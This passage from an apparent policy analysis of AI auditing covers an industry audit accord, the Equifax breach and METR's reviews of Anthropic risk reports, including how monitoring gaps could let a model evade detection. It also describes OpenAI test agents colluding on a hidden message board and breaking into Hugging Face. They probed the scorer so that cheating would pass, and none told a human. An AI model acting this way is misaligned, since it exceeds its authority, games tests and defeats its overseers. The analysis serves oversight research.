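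The auditor's task does not include release decisions. The board committee oversees the auditors, and nobody outside the company has to check whether the committee is independent, understands what it reads or could delay a launch. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" makes the scope even looser. One company might hire an accounting firm to examine its monitoring for six months, another might have a research group test one model for two weeks, and both could argue that they had kept the promise.

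### Deadlines for hiring, but not for finishing

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. The December list of companies includes SpaceX in place of xAI.

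The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The other deadlines also come in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor will apply. A contract signed in December would have to describe the scope without them. The board committee then reviews compliance when the auditor can hardly have found anything. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a quick, ad hoc review takes six to eight weeks. An auditor who started on 31 December would finish such a review between 11 and 25 February, after the committee was due to meet. The directors will probably have to rely on what management and the new internal team tell them.

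An auditor hired early can warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to check. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging its own work. It would be safer for the auditor to say only whether a standard is clear enough to test, and to let the company decide how strict it should be.

There are no penalties for missing a date. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to watch. Semafor, which first reported the dates, was more favourable and judged that the meeting added weight to the agreement (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). That is fair in a limited sense, since after 31 December anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company that cannot will have visibly broken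 its commitment.

The Illinois Act may also give the accord some indirect force. The Act's ban on misleading statements has no delayed start, so it should apply from January 2027, a year before the first compulsory audits. If a large developer announced that its auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had not, the attorney general could seek a penalty. The accord does not require companies to publish the auditor's findings, so a company could avoid this risk by announcing nothing.

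Companies subject to both arrangements could use the accord's audit to prepare for the Illinois one. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the Illinois duty begins. The auditor hired under the accord could carry it out during 2027, testing both whether controls work and whether the company keeps the promises in its framework. This would cover more than either arrangement requires. If the company could not prove it had kept some of its promises, it would find out in time to improve its records.

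### An audit firm's criticism

The most detailed public criticism of the accord's audit clause is *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune. Avani Desai argues that the signatories called for independent assessments but did not define who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Without those definitions, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and Fortune discloses this at the top of the article. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring such firms more business and keep out some competitors.

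The factual part of the criticism holds up despite the commercial interest, because the published terms do leave all of these points open. Desai's example of a misleading audit is also realistic. In it, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The commercial interest matters more when judging the proposed remedies. Desai recommends accreditation "where appropriate", along with minimum qualifications and independent quality review. These could raise standards, but they would suit established assurance firms more than small research groups such as METR, which may understand the models better. Desai concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

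The Illinois Act already meets some of these complaints with its rules on competence, fees and disclosure, but it deals less well with two others. A firm that helped design a company's controls may be able to audit them later, because the Act forbids a financial interest but does not say whether a past consulting contract counts as one. And although the fee cannot depend on the findings, a company that dislikes them can hire a different auditor the following year.

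Desai thinks the real test of independent oversight comes when an auditor finds something the developer would rather not hear. Illinois requires the company to publish such a finding, with redactions, but does not require it to act on the auditor's recommendations. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but nobody outside the company has to check that it did.

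## Equifax: audit findings that were not acted on

In 2015, internal auditors at Equifax, one of the three main US credit bureaus, told the company that it was leaving thousands of known security flaws unfixed. Two years later, intruders got in through a known flaw that Equifax had not fixed and took personal data on about 148 million Americans. Gomez and colleagues use the breach as their example of how governance audits can become disconnected from technical reality.

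Outsiders seldom learn what a company's internal auditors reported, but several government bodies investigated Equifax and published what its auditors had found. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published its own report in 2019. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined Equifax's UK subsidiary £11.2 million, a sum reduced because the subsidiary agreed to settle. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2023) gives the most detail on who knew about the audit.

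### What the auditors counted in 2015

A patch is a software update that closes a security flaw. According to the Senate subcommittee, Equifax had no separate written policy on patching until 2015. The new policy gave staff 48 hours to patch a critical flaw, and the internal auditors then checked whether staff followed it.

The auditors found more than 1,000 known flaws of at least medium severity on Equifax's internet-facing systems, and more than 7,500 of high or critical severity on its internal systems. About 75 per cent of the first group and 93 per cent of the second were over 90 days old, or roughly 7,700 of the 8,500 flaws in total.

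The auditors concluded that the patching controls were "not adequately designed", so missed deadlines by staff were not the only problem. The Senate subcommittee described two of the design problems. Equifax largely trusted staff to install patches without checking that they had, and it had no complete inventory of its computers and software. Without an inventory, a company can receive a warning about a piece of software and not realize that it uses that software.

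Equifax made some of the repairs, and managers reported progress on them. But the Senate subcommittee found that the company never carried out a follow-up audit and that several of the problems from 2015 remained in 2017.

### How the intruders got in and stayed

On 8 March 2017 the US government's computer emergency team warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a tool for building web applications. A patch was already available. Equifax's security staff passed on the warning the next day, but their mailing list was out of date and missed some of the people who had to install the patch. The employee who led the team responsible for the affected software received the warning but did not realise that it applied. Equifax also ran a scanner to look for such flaws, but it searched only the top-level directories, and the flaw was in a subdirectory.

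Intruders were probing Equifax's systems by 10 March. They began their attack on 13 May through a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Fortune's *Equifax hack lasted for 76 days, compromised 148 million people* (2018) reports that the intruders then found a file of unencrypted user names and passwords and used these to reach data elsewhere in the company. SecurityWeek reports that they located unencrypted personal data 265 times.

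Equifax had a device meant to detect data leaving the site, but it couldn't read encrypted traffic because its digital certificate, a file that proves a machine's identity and expires on a set date, had expired. The House Oversight Committee reported that the certificate expired 19 months before Equifax discovered the breach, while the Senate subcommittee reported eight months. By either account, it expired around the end of 2015 or later, so the patch auditors would probably have found it still valid if they had looked.

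Equifax discovered the intruders on 29 July, when they had been in its systems for 76 days by the House's count and 78 by the Senate's. The flaw had been open for 145 days, according to the House report as quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*. The FCA counts 147.9 million victims in the US, 13.8 million in the UK and 19,000 in Canada. For 12.3 million of the UK victims, the intruders got only a name and date of birth.

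### Which layer failed

*Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, lists four factors that Equifax blamed for the breach after its own investigation: identification, detection, segmentation of access to databases, and data governance. The failure to act on the 2015 audit is not among them. GAO relied on documents and interviews from Equifax and its security consultant and did not verify the company's controls itself, so the list is largely the company's view of what went wrong.

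The official reports together list more failures. None of the failures is at the model level, since Equifax had no equivalent of a model.

| Failure | Layer | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The warning missed people who had to install the patch | System | Compare the mailing list with the people responsible for each system |
| The scanner skipped subdirectories | System | Put a harmless copy of a known flaw in one and run the scan |
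| The monitoring device could not read encrypted traffic | System | Send dummy personal data out and see whether anyone notices |
| Passwords lay in an unencrypted file | System | Search the servers for such files |
| Lines of authority in IT management were unclear | Governance | Ask who must act on a warning and who checks that they did |
| Nobody re-audited patching after 2015 | Governance | Ask for evidence that each finding is closed |
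| The UK board accepted general reassurance | Governance | Read what it received and what its members asked |

The expired certificate could be classed as a system-level or a governance-level failure. A single missed renewal would be a system-level fault, but Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains. A lapse on that scale suggests that nobody with authority was making sure certificates were renewed. The House Oversight Committee traced the company's security problems to its management structure, which had left an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out.

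### A certificate without the report behind it

Equifax's US parent company held ISO 27001 certification before the breach. The executive responsible for security at the UK subsidiary relied on that certification and a certificate for the payment card industry's security standard as evidence that British data was safe on the parent's servers in Georgia.

The executive saw the ISO certificates but not the audit reports behind them. The first page of such a certificate confirmed that the company had passed, the second gave the scope, and an appendix listed the territories. The FCA does not state the scope, so it is unclear whether the dispute website was included. If it was, the company was certified despite a broken patching process on that site, and if it wasn't, the certificate was no evidence about the site. The FCA concluded that relying on the certificates was not sufficient, particularly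 for an executive who knew about the concerns raised in the patch audit.

Certification auditors can also find governance problems. When the British Standards Institution assessed Equifax's UK subsidiary against ISO 27001 in 2018 and 2019, it reported that the subsidiary could not see enough of its parent's security results. The auditors could not close that finding in either year. A customer who saw only a certificate would also have missed this finding.

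### Good paperwork or an unrepaired fault

Gomez and colleagues read the case as one in which oversight was formally sound but technical controls were failing. The company's documents give this reading some support, and could have impressed an auditor who read nothing else. In September 2016 the UK board adopted a statement that the company aimed to "avoid" security incidents involving sensitive data, using the strongest word on its scale. Its risk register covered hackers exploiting a software flaw and listed monthly vulnerability scans among the controls against a breach.

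A closer reading of Equifax's governance documents would have raised doubts without any technical work. The UK company's risk register did not list its parent as a supplier, although the parent stored data on millions of British people, and its outsourcing policy did not address the risk of sending data to another company in its group. The FCA judged the whole risk framework deficient for this reason. Lines of authority in the US were also unclear, so Equifax's governance was arguably not sound even on paper.

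The record better supports the other reading of the case, that a system-level audit found the weakness and governance failed to get it repaired. In 2016 the UK board heard that the number of patches still needed was falling, and the minutes record that the board was satisfied. On 7 June 2017 the security executive told the board that patching had "materially reduced" the vulnerability of the firm's workstations and servers. By then the intruders had been inside the parent's systems for 25 days. The FCA found no evidence that any director asked how much patching remained or how long it was taking.

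The reassurance may have been accurate. If staff had fixed 95 per cent of the 1,000 flaws on internet-facing systems, that would have been a material reduction, but it would have left 50 flaws that attackers could use. To know whether a finding is closed, a board needs to know how many flaws are past their deadline and how old the oldest one is.

The FCA is not entirely consistent about how much the directors knew. It writes that they would have learned of the patch audit if they had asked the parent company for its security audits, but also that they received an update on that audit in June 2017. They probably knew there had been an audit but had never read it.

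They also depended on an executive who reported to the parent's global head of security, whose part of the group did the work in question. The UK company had a contractual right to audit its parent but never used it, although it regularly sent independent auditors to other suppliers. Senior staff told the FCA that even suggesting such an audit would have been inappropriate, and one resigned over the parent's attitude.

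In October 2016 the directors held a closed session on the parent's influence and concluded that they had enough autonomy. The company had never audited its parent, which a governance auditor would have learned by asking how often it had done so. An auditor who read only the minutes would have counted the session as evidence of independence.

Most of this evidence is about the UK board, which could not order repairs in Georgia. The parent company could, but the evidence about it is thinner, consisting mainly of the missing follow-up audit and the House staff's criticism of the management structure. Both support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence of what the parent's directors knew.

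The second reading also has a gap. The 2015 auditors could not have found the Struts flaw, which became public in 2017, but they did find problems in the patching process that later failed to fix it. Because their audit dealt with patching, it explains how the intruders got in better than why nobody noticed them for eleven weeks. Even if Equifax had fixed every patching problem the audit found, its monitoring device might still have been unable to detect intruders. To catch both faults, Equifax needed to follow up on the 2015 audit and have a new one cover detection.

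### Following up earlier findings

An audit plan that ranks only current risks can leave out old findings because managers have reported that they are being dealt with. Equifax's history is a reason to keep every serious open finding in the audit plan, whichever layer it came from, until an auditor has tested the repair.

Tracing the latest critical warning from the day it arrived to every machine it affects is a better test than working through the original list of flaws. If Equifax had patched all 8,500 flaws by the end of 2016, an auditor could have closed the finding, but the same broken process would still have missed the Struts warning a little over two months later. With a 48-hour deadline, Equifax should have patched Struts by about 11 March 2017. An auditor who traced that warning at any time in the next nine weeks would have had a chance of finding the unpatched flaw before the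 attack began.

Audit follow-up might still have missed the problem, because Equifax lacked a full inventory and its scanner was checking the wrong location. An auditor who accepted the scan results would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the staff. Follow-up therefore has to use evidence that does not come from the control being tested.

At an AI developer, this approach is easiest to apply to access controls, monitoring and release procedures. If auditors found that incident logs were missing, for example, they can later plant a test incident and check whether the logs record it. The approach is harder to apply to the model. Everyone at Equifax agreed on what counted as a repaired server, and an auditor could check for one by its software version. A developer that finds a hidden tendency in a model can train against it, but the training may remove the behaviour only from cases that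 resemble the auditor's examples. Equifax had no component that its own makers understood so poorly, so its history doesn't show when to close a finding of that kind.

The Equifax case shows that a company can have an accurate audit finding for well over a year without it protecting anyone. One breach doesn't show how often audits prevent harm, though. Congress investigated Equifax because the repairs failed. A company that acts on its auditors' findings and keeps intruders out does not get a 14-month inquiry, so the successes are mostly invisible.

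The same could happen under the Illinois Act, which lets a developer change auditors every year and does not require it to act on their recommendations. A new auditor could guard against this by insisting on a contract that provides access to the previous auditor's unredacted report and time to test whether the developer has fixed each material deviation in it.

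## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An auditor can also examine a developer's argument that risk is low. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report, part of which argues that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of 15 July. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by quietly sabotaging safety research. The argument draws on tests of the models, the safeguards around them and the company's own procedures. METR reviewed the argument in October, and its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly for only one of the reasons Anthropic gave.

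The most capable models the report covered were Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2, which Anthropic's staff already used heavily. In February, Anthropic had rated the risk "very low". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which models gained access to real computer systems during tests, after a misconfigured test environment left them connected to the internet. The company blamed its own operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

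### Could not, would not, or would not get away with it

A developer can argue that its model could not cause a catastrophe (a capability-based argument), would not try to (an alignment-based argument), or would be stopped by safeguards if it tried (a safeguard-based argument). The alignment-based argument depends on how the company trained the model and how the model behaved in tests. Anthropic used all three arguments and divided its case into eight claims.

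| Anthropic's claim, in short | Layer | What an auditor would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Model | Capability tests that allow for deliberate underperformance |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Model | Complete incident records |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Model | Behaviour tests, training records, experience with earlier models |
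| 4. Expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is low | Model | Tests in many realistic situations |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | System | Monitoring logs and planted test cases |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from the misalignment in claim 3 | System | The same, with a model that tries to evade them |
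| 7. The company has considered enough of the ways harm could happen | All three | A list drawn up independently |
| 8. The risk that someone makes a model misaligned on purpose is low | System and governance | Records of who can change the training and who approved changes |

In claim 6, Anthropic considered its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned in everything it did and nobody had noticed. Its argument therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that no such model exists. The company supported claim 3 with experience of earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of how it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. It rated hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds alone, and "very unlikely" on all four together.

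Combining evidence this way is reasonable if the four grounds are independent. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 per cent chance that a model is secretly misaligned, and each ground cuts the odds to a third of what they were. Four independent grounds reduce the chance to 0.3 per cent. But the good record of earlier models probably rests in part on the same kind of behaviour tests, so a flaw in those tests would weaken both grounds. If the four provide only as much evidence as two independent ones, the chance is 2.7 per cent, about nine times as high. An auditor can find this sort of weakness just by reading the argument closely.

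### What METR had to work with

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR could therefore do little more than read the report closely. The internal version included passages that the public could not see, but a reviewer who has only the company's document can't easily discover relevant facts that the company left out.

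Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The review came out on 20 October, nearly ten weeks after the report and more than three months after the date the report covers. By then Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the finding did not cover.

The most important withheld material concerned monitoring. According to ai.rud.is (2026), a personal blog that covered the report from a security angle, Anthropic admits in the public version that monitoring missed some of the work done by AI agents and could be disabled in simple ways. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version, to keep them out of search engines and future training data. That is a good reason, since a model that learned about the weaknesses could exploit them. But the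 redactions meant that outsiders had to judge the safeguards without the evidence most likely to count against them.

### What METR concluded about each premise

METR broadly accepted Anthropic's case on capability. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

METR was much less satisfied with the evidence on alignment, which it called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If the methods would miss it, a reassuring report is weak evidence of safety, as is a clean result from an audit that misses most hidden goals.

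METR had already raised similar doubts in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were (METR, 2026). One reason for such doubts is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents also missed one. The company had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and it found the three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material METR had requested. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found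 nothing else as serious.

The withheld examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even the public figures were modest. ai.rud.is reports that about half of the text Anthropic's AI agents processed passed through the main monitor at some point, and that researchers read about 50 cases a week after a second filter.

The risk from half coverage depends on which half is unmonitored. If it is random, a single act of sabotage has at least a 50 per cent chance of going undetected, but a model that commits five separate acts has only a 3 per cent chance that all of them fall outside the monitor's coverage. If the unmonitored half consists of particular tools, a model working in one of them could repeat the sabotage indefinitely without being detected. An auditor therefore needs to know where the gaps are as well as how large they are. A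 METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March attacking the monitoring system to find gaps. The attacks revealed several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

It is not unusual for METR to accept a conclusion but criticise the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different section of Anthropic's February report, which argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement instead on its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation.

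An auditor can agree that a company's conclusion is probably true without finding that the company has shown it to be true. A board or regulator that reads only "METR agrees" would miss this distinction. The second finding is more useful for judging whether to trust the company's next report.

### Why a conclusion based on capability wears out

If the risk from a model is low mainly because its capability is limited, a more capable model can be much riskier. As a rough example, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 2 per cent chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 50 per cent chance that the safeguards would miss it. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 2,000. If a stronger model had a 40 per cent chance of being able to carry out the plan and nothing else changed, the risk would rise to 1 in 100.

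To bring it back to 1 in 2,000, the safeguards would have to miss only 1 such plan in 40 instead of 1 in 2. A monitor that covered half of the agents' work could not do that alone. Anthropic also had sandboxes, human review of code changes and protection for the weights, any of which might stop a plan the monitor missed. But an auditor would need evidence that these controls work together against a capable model trying to get past them. METR's agreement with the July conclusion did not provide that evidence.

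The capability premise is already much weaker than it was in 2025, when Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR agreed, and recommended that the company find ways to establish upper limits on the capabilities of future models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Eight months later, METR's hardest software tasks were too easy to establish such a limit for Mythos 5. The two findings use different measures, but the margin between what models can do and what would make them dangerous has clearly shrunk.

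The margin may also be shrinking faster. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that most of the METR staff who studied the question thought that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. A margin that would have lasted a year at the old pace lasts six months at twice that pace, about nine months at 1.3 times and four months at three times. An argument that an annual audit finds sound could easily be out of date well before the next audit.

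Relying on limited capability still has merit, because a tester can give a model a hard task and see whether it succeeds, whereas nobody has a comparable way to measure whether it would behave well when unobserved. METR was sensible to put most weight on the premise it could best check. But evidence for the other premises takes time to build, so the work has to start while the capability argument still holds. An auditor could ask the company to state in advance which result would end its reliance on limited capability, and which safeguards would have to pass which tests before then.

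### How METR reviewed the 2025 pilot

METR received more material for its first review of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by the company's models was very low but not fully negligible. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 and published it ten weeks later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what METR received: the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, samples of test data, and the evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 was below a danger threshold for autonomy. Anthropic also answered METR's questions in writing and on calls.

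METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its review depended on, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability, that the model had no surprising features unknown to METR, and that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions. METR asked Anthropic to let its staff see the answers, so that any employee who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. It interviewed only one, and found no substantial inconsistency.

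The checklist uncovered a significant error. If training punishes a model for the suspicious reasoning that monitors look for, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out of what it writes. Anthropic first answered that Opus 4 had been under negligible pressure of this kind. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Testing the finished model probably would not have revealed this so directly.

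METR then rated each claim separately. It agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks. It mostly agreed that the model could not hide its reasoning on such tasks, but thought it might be able to act on a simple harmful aim without writing down its reasoning. It also mostly agreed that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals, but doubted that Anthropic's tests had ruled out a model that behaved well because it recognised it was being tested. METR thought the experiments with planted faults did little to resolve this doubt because the faults were broad and easy to trigger.

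None of these disagreements overturned the main conclusion, partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. The first version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. Anthropic corrected many of them, so the published version listed 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones.

METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power used to train the model or publish the company's answers to the checklist. Brundage and colleagues later rated the review AAL-1 on their assurance scale.

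### More access, but not in a straight line

The 2026 review used a narrower range of evidence than the pilot did.

| | Pilot review, October 2025 | Misalignment review, October 2026 | Automated research review, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR used | Unredacted report, internal documents, checklist, written answers, calls and interviews | Internal version of the report | Private version of the report, scores for unreleased models, training data on progress, talks with researchers |
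| Anthropic's power over the text | Review intended to protect confidential information | Veto and redaction | Redaction of non-public information |
| METR's view of the risk | Low | Low, mainly because capability was limited | Low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

The terms had improved by the time the October review came out. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026), the editor of the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reported that the company would have no veto over what the METR staff published about risk. METR had agreed to the misalignment review before this announcement and did it under the older terms.

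With better access, METR reached a sharper finding in November. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two, which it treated as a warning threshold. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on this and much other internal data, concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

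Readers could check less of this than of the pilot review. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He was replying to the November assessment, not to the October criticism of alignment evidence and monitoring.

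The company's argument for the redactions is plausible, but the more an auditor learns from inside a company, the more of the auditor's reasoning the company may want to hide. The public then has to rely on the auditor's judgement. Six people working on company hardware alongside its staff could also become reluctant to criticise them. An outsider could check for this by seeing whether METR's private requests for changes are stricter than its published conclusions, but would need access to both.

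*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic objection that talk of "auditing" may be premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standard claims that an auditor can cleanly verify. METR's reviews support this objection where the dispute is over how much weight to give a test, since two careful experts could disagree. The objection is weaker for factual premises. The question of whether training put pressure on a model's reasoning has a definite answer, and METR's checklist led the company to correct its account.

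### Whether either review examined governance

METR's 2025 review touched on governance but did not audit it. METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the documents it relied on. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. This answer came from management, and the lack of reports could mean either that staff had nothing to report or that they did not trust the process. METR's request that employees see the checklist answers was a better check, though it tested whether Anthropic had told METR the truth rather than how Anthropic made decisions.

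The 2026 report gave a governance auditor more to follow up. It had a section on how Anthropic reviews a model before staff start to use it, and another on changes to the governance of risk reports. It also disclosed lapses, several of which thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In one, unmonitored agents had unrestricted access to sensitive resources. In another, training had again put pressure on models' written reasoning. Given the error in the 2025 checklist, an auditor would want to know whether the training lapse was a new fault or an old one that nobody had fixed.

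METR had only Anthropic's report, so it could not check whether the reviews took place as described. Checking the case of the unmonitored agents would have required finding out who gave them access, how long they had it, and whether the person responsible for monitoring knew. The answers could also have changed METR's view of the safeguards, because even a good monitor does not protect a system where it has been left off.

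Model 2 raises the most important governance question. It had not been released to the public, but staff were already using it to write software and generate training data, so the decision that exposed the company to risk was the one to allow internal use. An auditor could ask for the signed record of the review that was supposed to come before internal use and compare its date with the day most employees gained access. METR's November work already drew on access dates, so it was missing only the signed record.

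## The Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents

A model can do serious damage before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. On 26 August the company published a technical report, and three outside researchers it had invited to investigate published their own findings. The two accounts give enough detail to ask what an audit of each layer could have found beforehand.

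### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit flaws in software and retrieve a hidden code, or flag, as proof. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone without internet access. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another came from that group.

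On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software service that all the agents could reach, and others answered. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They exploited previously unknown software flaws and used login credentials that other people had left exposed online. This let them run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and download four private code repositories.

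Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it said the agents were after the test's solutions. Within hours of meeting on the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. The scorer made no such check, and the attack could not have raised their scores.

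The two explanations overlap. An AI classifier labelled 97 of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as interested in the scorer, and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely.

On 19 July, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. An alert that day led staff to the agents, and on 20 July OpenAI connected them with the break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. Between the announcement and that discovery, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

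### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The middle column of the table is documented, almost entirely by OpenAI, and the right-hand column is inferred in hindsight.

| Date | What staff saw and did | What an audit might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | A search of other training runs would probably have found more cases |
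| 27 June | Responders traced an alert to test agents that were using a message board; on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required | Stopping the run might have limited the damage to the shared service, which failed on 4 July |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline and rebuilt it | An attack exercise on the rebuilt service might have found other ways out |
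| 7 July | OpenAI approved a restart of the tests | Someone who knew about May and June might have refused |

These warnings probably look clearer now than they did at the time. OpenAI's report does not give the number of other alerts its staff handled in those weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how much these stood out.

### Testing one agent or many

Testing the research model one agent at a time could have revealed part of the problem. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also become more common. An auditor with those records might have spotted both trends in June, although OpenAI searched for them with monitors it had improved in response to the incident.

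An audit's findings would have depended heavily on the test conditions. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. An auditor who tested the model only with that setup would have seen very little of the behaviour. Short tests would also have understated it, because agents with more room to reason were more likely to use the board.

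Even a good test of single agents can miss a rare action that matters only when many agents run together. Suppose 1 agent in 10,000 would start a message board. An auditor who tested 500 agents separately would have a 95 per cent chance of never seeing it happen. If 20,000 agents ran together, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one would start a board, and the other agents would only have to find it.

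Once agents found the real board, they behaved differently. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on it during the attack quickly joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned that it should continue anyway, since the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Other agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Auditors would learn little about this behaviour from a test of how far an agent will go to raise its own score.

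Some of the agents that got into OpenAI's cluster on 19 July ran on a second internal model, in a separate test, and used keys and code left behind by earlier agents running on a different model. An audit of either model alone could not have measured what the second model would do with those keys and code.

An auditor could have studied this beforehand by putting a group of agents in a sealed copy of the test environment, giving them impossible tasks, and planting a message from a supposed peer that proposed cheating. The auditor would then count how many agents joined in and how many told a human. In the real incident, no agent told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it, some of which saw no way to reach anyone. Repeating the exercise with a reporting channel would show whether the lack of one was the obstacle.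 Nobody knows whether a small group would have behaved as the 1,200 agents did.

The research model might not have been in an audit's scope. Only a few OpenAI staff used it, so an audit plan built around product launches would have left it out. The Illinois Act might not have helped, because it has companies describe how they review models before release or extensive internal use, and use by a few researchers may not count as extensive.

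### Isolation, alerts and records

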